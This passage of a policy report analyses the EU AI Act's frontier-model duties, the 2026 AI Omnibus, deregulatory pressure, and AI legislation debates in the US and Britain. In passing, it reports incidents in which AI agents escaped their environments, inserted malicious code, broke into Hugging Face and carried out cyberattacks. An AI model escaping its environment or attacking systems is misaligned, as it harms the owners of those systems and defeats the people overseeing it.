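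Christoph treats three of the Act's duties as parts of one process. Evaluations produce evidence about what a model can do, documentation lets others check that evidence, and incident reports reveal what the evaluations missed. For this to work across borders, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra must understand a report written for Brussels. Each report would therefore state which version of the model the testers examined, how much access they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, which statistical tests they used and which dangers they covered. Companies could still choose their own tests.

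Suppose five regulators each want a different package that costs €4 million to prepare, for a total of €20 million. If a more detailed European package cost €8 million and all five accepted it, the developer would save €12 million, even if none of the other four copied the AI Act. OpenAI already does something similar by using one framework for California and the EU and treating the Code's Model Reports as the transparency reports that California requires.

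Christoph makes four recommendations. The first is that the AI Office publish a standard template for evaluation results, which Christoph wanted before enforcement began in August 2026, and endorse minimum conditions for outside evaluators. The second is that European standards bodies link their standards to foreign equivalents, such as the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. The third is that the AI Office classify incidents to match the OECD's reporting system and use the data to improve the Code. The fourth is that AI safety institutes agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report.

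Getting governments to agree on what a report must contain is a more modest goal than exporting the AI Act, and probably a more achievable one, because they would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. The benefit for safety would also be limited, since a regulator could understand a report and still have no power to make the developer fix the danger it described. Model Reports go to the AI Office, so another government would also need the developer or the EU to share them.

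Christoph expects the approach to work best in countries that import AI, because those that want to build their own may prefer to develop their own evaluators, even at higher cost. Here Christoph partly concedes the point of critics such as Crum, who expects governments to borrow selectively from one another. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, are the least likely to adopt European paperwork just because it is convenient.

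## Pressure to weaken the rules for the sake of competitiveness

A developer has little reason to reorganise its work around an EU rule that may not last. If it expects lawmakers to postpone a duty by two years, it saves money by waiting to comply, both in Europe and elsewhere. The Brussels effect therefore depends partly on companies believing that the rules will survive. Since 2024, European politicians and business leaders have given them reasons to doubt that they will.

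### How a law loses force

Lawmakers can weaken a law openly by postponing its deadlines or narrowing its scope. Either change needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council and produces a public text. The Commission can weaken the same law more quietly by publishing guidelines that interpret a duty narrowly, or by accepting poor answers from companies and never opening a case. Lenient enforcement is the hardest to detect, because a regulator that is carefully preparing a case looks much like one that has decided not to act.

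### From the Draghi report to the AI Omnibus

Mario Draghi's *The Future of European Competitiveness*, published in September 2024, gave critics of EU regulation an authoritative text to cite. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He listed the AI Act's extra duties on models above the compute threshold as an example of excessive caution, and noted that some leading models already exceeded that threshold. The rules for frontier developers were therefore among the original targets of this criticism.

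The campaign to pause the EU's AI Act intensified in the summer of 2025, shortly before its duties on general-purpose models began. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties began on 2 August as planned.

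After that, the pressure shifted towards the high-risk rules. In a September 2025 speech, Draghi said that the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines had made developers' duties clearer. He asked to pause only the next stage, the high-risk rules. Two months later, the Commission made much the same distinction between developers' duties and the high-risk rules when it proposed the AI Omnibus.

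The Omnibus, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), officially attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory was less charitable, saying in Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (2026) that the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". The two explanations are compatible. Missing standards are a good reason to postpone a rule, but they do not explain why the Omnibus also permanently narrowed some of the rules.

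The hardest negotiations were about ordinary products. According to a Council of the EU (2026) negotiating paper, Parliament wanted to move a group of product-safety laws to a different section of the Act's first annex. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in that section, which are regulated mainly through the law for each type of product. Parliament and the Council failed to reach an expected deal in late April 2026 because they still disagreed about this annex. In the end they moved only machinery. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started.

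### What the Omnibus changed

The table compares the main rules before and after the Omnibus.

| Part of the AI Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | Rules start on 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Rules start on 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | The AI Act applies directly | Machinery law takes over, with matching requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
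| Safety components | Broader definition | Excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety |
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that staff know enough | Companies must support learning, but need not guarantee any level |
| Marking AI-generated content | Starts on 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market get until 2 December 2026 |
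| Sexual deepfakes made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026, with some exceptions |
| Duties on general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 55) | In force since 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties (Articles 88 to 94 and 101) | Starts on 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay will have a lasting effect on some products. The high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the old timetable, a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply. Now its maker can keep selling the same version to new customers without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

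The AI Act may be narrowed further. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that companies can skip the matching parts of the Act. Under the Omnibus, this must not reduce the overall level of protection, but the Commission will have to judge which requirements are equivalent.

These changes matter mainly for people whom an automated system might treat unfairly or injure. They matter somewhat for catastrophic risk, because the postponed rules also cover AI that helps run critical infrastructure such as power grids. But the high-risk rules never required a frontier developer to test whether its model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

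### What it did to the rules for frontier developers

The Omnibus made one change to the chapter on general-purpose models. It removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code of practice through a binding measure that gave the code general validity across the EU, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result.

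This is a small loss for safety advocates. The Commission had not used the power for the 2025 Code, so no developer's duties changed. But advocates can no longer ask the Commission to use it to strengthen the Code's legal status.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power, though mostly over AI systems rather than the models underneath them. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the main changes. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and policing.

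For these systems, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to keep data. If a company refuses to cooperate, they can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, that would be up to €5 million a day. A company that breaks the rules may also have to pay for the investigation.

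The chapter on general-purpose models gives the AI Office no comparable power to search offices or impose daily penalties. As a result, officials could inspect OpenAI's Dublin office to check whether ChatGPT labels its output properly, but not to check how OpenAI secures the model itself. They might be able to use some of what they found, because the European Parliament and Council allow the AI Office to use such information for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole. However, a developer would probably object if the AI Office used a product inspection as a pretext for investigating a model. The inspection power also applies only within the EU, and most frontier research takes place elsewhere.

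The AI Office's added responsibilities could leave its safety unit less time to test frontier models if the unit's specialists had to help with them. When a national authority asks the Office to look into a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. It must also arrange independent checks of some high-risk systems before they go on sale. The Omnibus says the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but it leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

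The Commission also kept preparing for enforcement while the Omnibus was being negotiated. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists procedural rules for general-purpose models among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Those rules, which cover model evaluations and fines, took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

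Overall, lawmakers did not weaken the part of the Act that matters most for catastrophic risk. They strengthened the AI Office's position in relation to the companies that build frontier models, but did not make the duty to reduce systemic risk stricter or give the Office new tools to enforce it.

### American trade pressure

The United States also threatened trade measures over European technology rules. In August 2025, President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. These threats were mainly about online platforms, competition law and digital taxes. Lutnick made his demand a few days after the Commission had proposed the Omnibus, so it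 cannot have caused the proposal, although earlier threats might have influenced it. Articles 51 to 55, which contain the main frontier duties, did not change, so American pressure has not weakened their text. Its influence on enforcement is harder to rule out, since the Commission might avoid imposing a large fine for fear of retaliation without saying so.

### The call to pace frontier models

By September 2026, some companies that build frontier models were asking for limits themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already written much of this into law in August 2025, which Amodei did not mention.

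Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea on 16 September in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. She warned that AI models could enable hacking on an unprecedented scale, and described self-improving models as a growing danger. She cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. She argued that since the people developing the technology were clear about the need to slow down, "we should be too." She called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place".

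Her proposals were more cautious than her warnings. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech, says the Commission will bring the main frontier developers together to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". The Commission also promises to keep working with other governments on evaluation, verification and early warning. The summary mentions no new legal duty on developers, and a meeting would give the Commission no power to stop companies if they decided to speed up again.

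In the same speech, *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), von der Leyen defended deregulation in other areas. She presented her economic plans as following the logic of the Draghi report and said that the Commission's 12 omnibus proposals were cutting administrative costs by about €17 billion a year. She also said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to gain the most from it. This concession matters to safety advocates because a government that does not expect to build frontier models has less to lose from strict rules for the companies that do.

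Experts had mixed reactions to the speech. Soares and Jahangir quote Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who found it unusually direct about the risks but thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also wanted to know what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system was under meaningful human control. Cori Crider, head of the Future of Tech Institute, disliked hearing Amodei's language "copied almost wholesale". Nicole Lemke, of the think tank interface, saw the invitation to developers as a sign that Europe wanted a role in governing frontier AI, but warned that it would need enough technical expertise of its own.

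Members of the European Parliament were divided too. Sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). This objection is stronger against pacing than against the AI Act's rules for models sold in Europe, because pacing would have to limit training and internal use in other countries.

Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) reports that national leaders at the Dublin summit in November discussed with Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton how to build a European AI industry and develop the technology responsibly. Mensch's company, Mistral, had backed the 2025 request for a pause, but Hinton's presence suggests that leaders were also taking catastrophic risk seriously. The discussion does not, however, commit any government to fund the AI Office or support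 it in a dispute with an American company.

### Steady erosion or selective pressure?

One interpretation of these events is that the AI Act is steadily eroding, starting with the high-risk rules. Lawmakers have already amended it once, through the Omnibus, which narrowed definitions as well as postponing dates. Companies have learned that a deadline can move if enough of them are not ready. Draghi and the companies behind the 2025 letter had both criticised the frontier rules, so a later omnibus could weaken those too.

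Alternatively, pressure may have fallen mainly on the high-risk rules, while incidents involving frontier models increased support for regulating those models. The text of the Omnibus fits the first half of this account well, because companies asked for a pause in both sets of rules and got one only for the high-risk rules. The ban on sexual deepfakes also shows that lawmakers can add a prohibition to a simplification law when a harm is visible and widespread.

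Lawmakers approved the Omnibus before Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in by OpenAI's models, so the incident cannot be the reason they spared the frontier rules. The Commission had already left the main frontier duties alone in its proposal of November 2025, and Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, followed by the Council on 29 June. The incident may have encouraged von der Leyen to speak out in September.

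A more likely explanation is that the frontier rules had fewer European opponents. The high-risk rules affect manufacturers, hospitals, banks and employers across the EU, whereas the frontier rules bind only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese. Those companies also had a Code to follow already, so the argument about missing standards did not apply to them in the same way.

If this explanation is right, the frontier rules are vulnerable to European success in AI, as they were in 2023 when France sided with Mistral. If a European company trained a frontier model in 2028, its government would have a domestic company to protect and could push to weaken the rules. An economic downturn or a trade dispute could have a similar effect.

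For now, the evidence suggests that competitive pressure has weakened selected parts of the legislation rather than steadily eroding all of it. Enforcement is harder to judge. The Commission has so far relied on written questions, which could reflect a new regulator's normal caution or the start of lenient enforcement. Leniency will be a much more convincing explanation if the Commission responds to another serious incident with only more written questions.

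### Defending existing rules or seeking new ones

Advocates can use the earlier expected-value model to compare defending existing rules with pursuing new ones. Preventing a duty's repeal is worth as much as winning the same duty. If advocates cut the chance of repeal from 8% to 3%, they gain five percentage points, as in the original example, worth 0.006 R. But if the chance of repeal is only 2%, they can gain at most two points. Because the Omnibus left the frontier duties in place, a large permanent campaign against their repeal would probably achieve little at present.

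Strengthening enforcement of existing duties looks more valuable than adding new ones. With the same invented figures for enforcement, coverage of risk and worldwide reach, an existing duty is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × R = 0.12 R. Raising the chance of enforcement by five points adds 0.012 R, twice as much as raising the chance of adopting a similar new duty by five points, because the AI Office might not enforce the new duty either. Legislation would be the better target if enforcement were much harder to influence.

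Advocates defending the law should therefore focus on the less visible ways it can weaken. They can watch whether the next Code drops a commitment, whether new guidelines narrow the definition of a serious incident, and whether the AI Office gets enough staff for its extra work. They can also ask the Commission to explain publicly, as far as confidentiality allows, why it has closed a case or chosen a milder measure. This work requires a few specialists who follow the details for years, but it costs much less than a public campaign.

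Safety advocates could put some of that effort into helping human-rights groups, which lost more from the Omnibus. If those groups fought the last delay alone, they may be less willing to defend the frontier rules next time.

Seeking new duties through an amendment is riskier. When lawmakers wrote the original Act, Parliament often wanted stricter rules than national governments did, but during the Omnibus negotiations it asked for broader exemptions for regulated products than it got. The same negotiations produced the ban on sexual deepfakes, so reopening the law does not always weaken it. An advocate who wants a licence requirement for large training runs should have a draft ready before the next serious incident.

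## The AI Act as a warning in American and British debates

Politicians who oppose AI regulation in the United States and Britain often present European law as a mistake to avoid. If that argument defeats safety duties that would otherwise have passed, advocates' work in Brussels does harm abroad. This backlash is B in the earlier expected-value model. In that example, a drop of about 1.6 percentage points in the chance of a US duty was enough to cancel the gain from a new EU duty.

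Opponents of an AI bill can cite the AI Act as a warning without knowing much about its contents. They can call the bill "European-style" without discussing its clauses, or claim that Europe regulated technology first and then fell behind. When the EU applies its rules to American companies, they can describe safety duties as foreign interference. Complaints from inside Europe make these arguments more persuasive. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) notes that people in European industry and government, especially in France and Germany, have called the Act too burdensome for start-ups.

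### The American case against European rules

On 11 February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the AI Action Summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry as a rebuke to Europe. He also made the sovereignty argument, complaining that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies (University of Arizona, *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*).

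Vance's detailed criticism of EU law concerned the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR. The AI Act's duties on frontier developers began only six months later, so he could not have been describing their effects. His supporters grouped all these laws under one label. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised him for rejecting "European-style, risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation. Critics often describe rules for online platforms as speech-limiting, but the term hardly fits a duty to protect a model from theft.

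Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much AI legislation, links European regulation to economic decline. In the committee's *We Must Do Both*, a record of his remarks, he contrasts President Clinton's "light touch" approach to the early internet with Europe's "heavy-handed" one. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* summarises his conclusion that America should treat AI as it treated the internet, because that policy helped it to "trounce Europe". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he warned against burdening AI developers with European-style regulation. In September he published a framework for what the committee called a "light-touch regulatory strategy".

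Cruz's claim that Europe required "prior approval" for internet businesses is doubtful, because the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 barred governments from requiring prior authorisation for online services. The phrase does not fit the AI Act's frontier rules either, because a developer can release a model without the Commission's permission. It comes closer to describing the outside checks that some high-risk systems need before sale.

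### Whether the comparison defeated American bills

Safety advocates suffered their most prominent defeat in September 2024, a few months after the EU adopted the AI Act, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risk from frontier models. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models without considering whether companies used them in "high-risk environments". He did not blame Europe, and on this point he was asking for something closer to the European approach, because the EU's rules for high-risk systems depend on how companies use them.

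A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower frontier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York's governor signed another frontier law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. By the end of that year more than 28 states had passed some kind of AI legislation, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led trade partnership. Cruz had also championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, an early attempt at preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, although the warning about Europe was already popular in Washington.

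State bills that resembled the EU's rules for high-risk systems did worse. Virginia's governor vetoed one in March 2025. Texas legislators removed most of the duties on private companies from another before passing it. Colorado passed one in 2024 and then postponed it. If the European comparison hurt any American bills, it most likely hurt these. But they also covered far more companies than a frontier law does, which could by itself explain their difficulties.

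Without the AI Act, opponents of AI regulation would probably have found other arguments. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, an American policy, on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris speech. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the federal government's opposition to state frontier laws to a concern that overregulation would hold back AI development. That concern would exist without the AI Act. Supporters of preemption also complain about a patchwork of 50 state regimes, which is a domestic problem. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation, charges that did not depend on Europe's example.

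In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The company was trying to avoid overlapping duties rather than endorsing strict regulation, but its request suggests that it did not expect citing EU rules to ruin its case with a Democratic governor.

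None of this rules out a small effect. If American legislators proposed 50 comparable bills, each with a 20% chance of passing, and the European comparison lowered that chance by 1.6 percentage points, it would defeat fewer than one extra bill on average. Nobody could distinguish that from bad luck. The comparison may also weaken bills before a vote, when a sponsor drops a strong clause to avoid it. The passage of SB 53 is compatible with this, because the bill was weaker than the one Newsom had vetoed.

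Opinion polls suggest that the European label is more of a problem among politicians than voters. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. They supported the aims of European regulation, but the question did not mention the EU. To measure the label's effect, a pollster would have to describe the same duty to two random groups and mention its European origin to only one.

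### Why Britain has no frontier law

Labour won the British general election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The government then left the expected bill out of its first legislative programme, as Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech* (2024) reported. The opposition Conservatives still warned of a "mystery bill" that would reduce jobs and investment "just as it has in the EU", according to The Stack's *King's Speech*. The AI Act entered into force about two weeks later, so no company had yet had to comply with it.

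Asked in January 2025 about the American and European approaches, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain could choose the one "in our best interest", NBC Bay Area reported. The following month, the press reported that ministers had delayed the frontier bill to stay close to the Trump administration. If so, the delay owed more to fear of displeasing Washington than to Europe's experience.

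The clearest British use of the AI Act as a warning came in 2026, when Starmer's government was seeking closer economic ties with the EU. TechRepublic's *UK Tech Ministers Opposing Government Plans to Align with EU AI Rules* reports that technology ministers resisted, fearing that British firms might have to follow the Act. City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* quotes a person briefed on the discussions, who called AI regulation "the biggest concern by far" and thought Britain's "laissez-faire approach" had attracted investment. British companies raised £7.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but TechRepublic adds that the quarter was busy for technology funding across Europe, so the figure is weak evidence that lighter rules attracted the money.

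That argument was about adopting the EU's whole law, a much bigger step than passing a short British bill on frontier models. The government did neither. Its legislative programme of May 2026 included a bill on alignment with the EU but none on AI, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026). Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that the programme did promise regulatory sandboxes, which temporarily relax rules so that companies can test new products.

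By October, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, cyberattacks by AI agents had increased the pressure to legislate. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan had overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but the law does not ban training itself. Even if Narayan were right, models built in California could still harm Britons.

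A few days later Narayan sounded more willing to act. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London, he promised "a British approach" and said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". His written statement to Parliament that day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), covered independent testing, a plan for incidents involving AI agents and possible changes to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, but did not propose a frontier bill.

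The government proposed an AI amendment to that cybersecurity bill on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. It would let ministers learn more about AI security incidents, with detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that ministers would gain broad powers to inspect developers anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. If an energy company relied on an AI model, for example, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier. The amendment was presented as a British proposal, and it is based on the security of essential services rather than on a model's capabilities, as the AI Act's frontier duties are. The caption to Smith's article nevertheless says that Britain is "following in the EU's regulatory footsteps".

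In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for much more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and that its AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The report identifies ten gaps. For example, Britain has no legal powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment, while the EU has versions of all three. The committee also wants controls on internal deployment, where the AI Act's coverage is uncertain.

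The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier law on 6 December. He said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

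Europe offers a partial test of Reynolds's argument, because it already has such a law and still receives frontier models. But public access differs from early access for government testers. Officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. That access is valuable. The institute recently found that two OpenAI systems could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. The EU's AI Office struggled for months to get access to some models before its enforcement powers began. Voluntary cooperation may therefore give Britain access that a legal power would not immediately replace. According to Narayan's statement, Britain worked with the US government as well as the companies to keep its access, which suggests that Washington could also take it away.

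### What the Act has cost Europe

The story of economic decline is based on a real weakness in European AI. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, estimated that European models were 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones. Excluding Google DeepMind, they counted three notable models from Europe in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China.

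They attribute the gap to several causes. The EU had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75% for the United States and 14% for China, though the data covered only 10–20% of AI supercomputers. Its start-ups attracted 6% of global AI venture funding. European companies also pay more for electricity, wait longer for permits to build data centres and lose many of the best researchers to American employers. The only regulatory cause in their summary of these weaknesses is the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which makes it harder to reuse personal data for training.

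The Centre for Future Generations, which has supported strong frontier rules, co-published that report, so a sceptic might discount its omission of the AI Act. But the dates support the omission, because the 2024 figures predate the Act's first bans, which took effect in February 2025. Companies and investors can react to a law before it applies, but Europe had trailed the United States in large technology companies long before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

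Market fragmentation is another plausible cause. Mario Draghi has cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that barriers between EU countries are equivalent to tariffs of about 45% on manufactured goods and 110% on services. A start-up in Lyon that wants customers in Germany and Poland would face those barriers even if lawmakers repealed the AI Act.

The evidence on whether regulation delays new models is better. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to the United States. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language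 support. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of these cases.

*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the same conclusion. GovAI's staff include a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code of Practice, so it is not hostile to the rules. But its study does attribute delays to other European regulation. Britain and the EU have similar privacy laws, and GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced them more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews that policymakers should take the risk of such delays seriously.

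Smith cites the 7% figure to argue against giving British ministers new powers over AI, but Britain had no frontier law during the study period, so such a law cannot have caused those delays. Delays have since become less common. The researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that American national security controls may now be a greater obstacle than regulation, after the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos.

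These findings cover only ten months in which the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied, all before the Commission could enforce them. Strict enforcement could still cause delays. The study also does not examine whether founders decided against starting companies in Europe, or started them there and then moved to California.

Some estimates of the Act's cost are much older than its frontier rules. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the Commission's proposal would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, who had produced some of the figures behind that estimate, replied that the costs would apply only to high-risk systems and mainly to companies that did not already meet similar requirements. The proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, so the estimate does not include the cost of the rules added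 later.

The frontier rules could still hurt Europe by discouraging its companies from trying to catch up, because many safety costs are fixed and so burden a small developer more than a large one. Suppose that testing and securing a model above the compute threshold costs $10 million a year. Negele and colleagues put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $10 billion in June 2025, and Mistral's projected revenue for that year at $60 million. The $10 million would be 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue and about 17% of Mistral's. This effect cannot explain why Europe has so few AI companies, because most start-ups never train a model above the threshold.

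### Criticism aimed at the wrong rules

Much of the criticism opponents use against frontier bills is about the EU's high-risk rules or other laws. The next table sorts the criticisms by the rules they concern.

| Criticism | Rules it fits best | Does it apply to the frontier duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies need approval before launch | Outside checks on some high-risk systems | No |
| Start-ups face too much paperwork | High-risk rules | Only if they train a model that carries systemic risk |
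| Technical standards are late | High-risk rules | Much less, because developers can follow the Code of Practice |
| New models reach Europe late | Data protection law | GovAI found no strong evidence of this up to May 2026 |
| The rules restrict speech | Digital Services Act | Hardly, though opponents might object to the duty to assess manipulation |
| The compute threshold will catch too many models | Frontier rules | Yes |
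| The Commission has too much discretion over which models to regulate | Frontier rules | Yes |

The same confusion affects other countries' decisions about whether to copy the Act. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found that few governments had followed the EU's model, and gave complexity, poor timing and high initial costs as reasons. Its main example of cost is a start-up that must pay auditors before it launches a product, a requirement that applies only to some high-risk systems.

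According to CEPA, South Korea's AI Basic Act borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency but required no outside audit, and its largest fine is about €21,000. This supports Crum's expectation that governments will borrow parts of EU law and leave the rest. It also suggests that the unpopular parts of the EU's AI Act can discourage governments from adopting the others, because a government that rejects the whole Act may never look closely at its short list of duties for frontier developers.

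CEPA thought that a single prominent AI failure could make the European model more attractive. In Britain, the incidents of 2026 led to a parliamentary report that recommends several powers the EU already has, but the government still opposes a law on frontier AI.

### How advocates have adapted

American sponsors have responded by writing narrower bills and avoiding European vocabulary. Wiener called even SB 1047 "light-touch" and argued that it would require companies to do what they had already promised. SB 53 went further by focusing on transparency and a small number of large developers. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, she said it built on California's law, and she did not appeal to European precedent. Opponents can still call such laws European, but the label is less convincing when a law is modeled on another American state's.

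In Britain, advocates can use Europe's experience to design a better bill. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, advised the new Labour government to set higher and clearer thresholds than the EU's, because the AI Act could capture many existing models and left companies unsure which rules applied to them. The Commons committee bases its case on gaps in British law and the need for public trust, and its summary does not mention the EU. The committee is also collecting evidence on a global convention, which would address Reynolds's objection that no country can act alone.

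If a bill's sponsor borrows a clause from the Code of Practice without saying so, researchers will undercount the de jure Brussels effect, and funders may conclude that work in Brussels achieves less than it does. The sponsor also can't cite the Code as evidence that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have already signed it, could meet a similar duty at little extra cost. An advocate can still make that point by citing the companies' existing commitments without saying who asked for them.

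Advocates in Brussels could reduce the backlash by supporting simpler rules for high-risk systems. That might remove some of foreign opponents' examples, but it would also anger human-rights groups. The AI Omnibus has already postponed the high-risk rules, and Reynolds's objections five months later did not depend on them. He was worried about losing access to American models, and simplifying European law would not remove that worry.

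## US state and federal law as a route to binding duties

Most frontier developers are American companies, so American law can govern parts of their work that EU law cannot easily reach. A California court can make a San Francisco company's managers testify, order the company to hand over records, and stop it from punishing an employee who reported a danger, even if the company has never sold the model in question. The EU's AI Office relies for compliance mainly on the company's wish to keep its European customers.

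The federal government can also act directly. In June 2026, an export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) objects that officials improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process, and calls on Congress to write proper rules instead. An emergency order can stop a model for 18 days, but it does not set requirements that developers must meet before they build the next one. So far, only states have passed laws that set such requirements.

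### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first frontier safety law in the country. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

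The final texts, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so it can have duties long before it sells anything. But most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and no products would be exempt from most of them.

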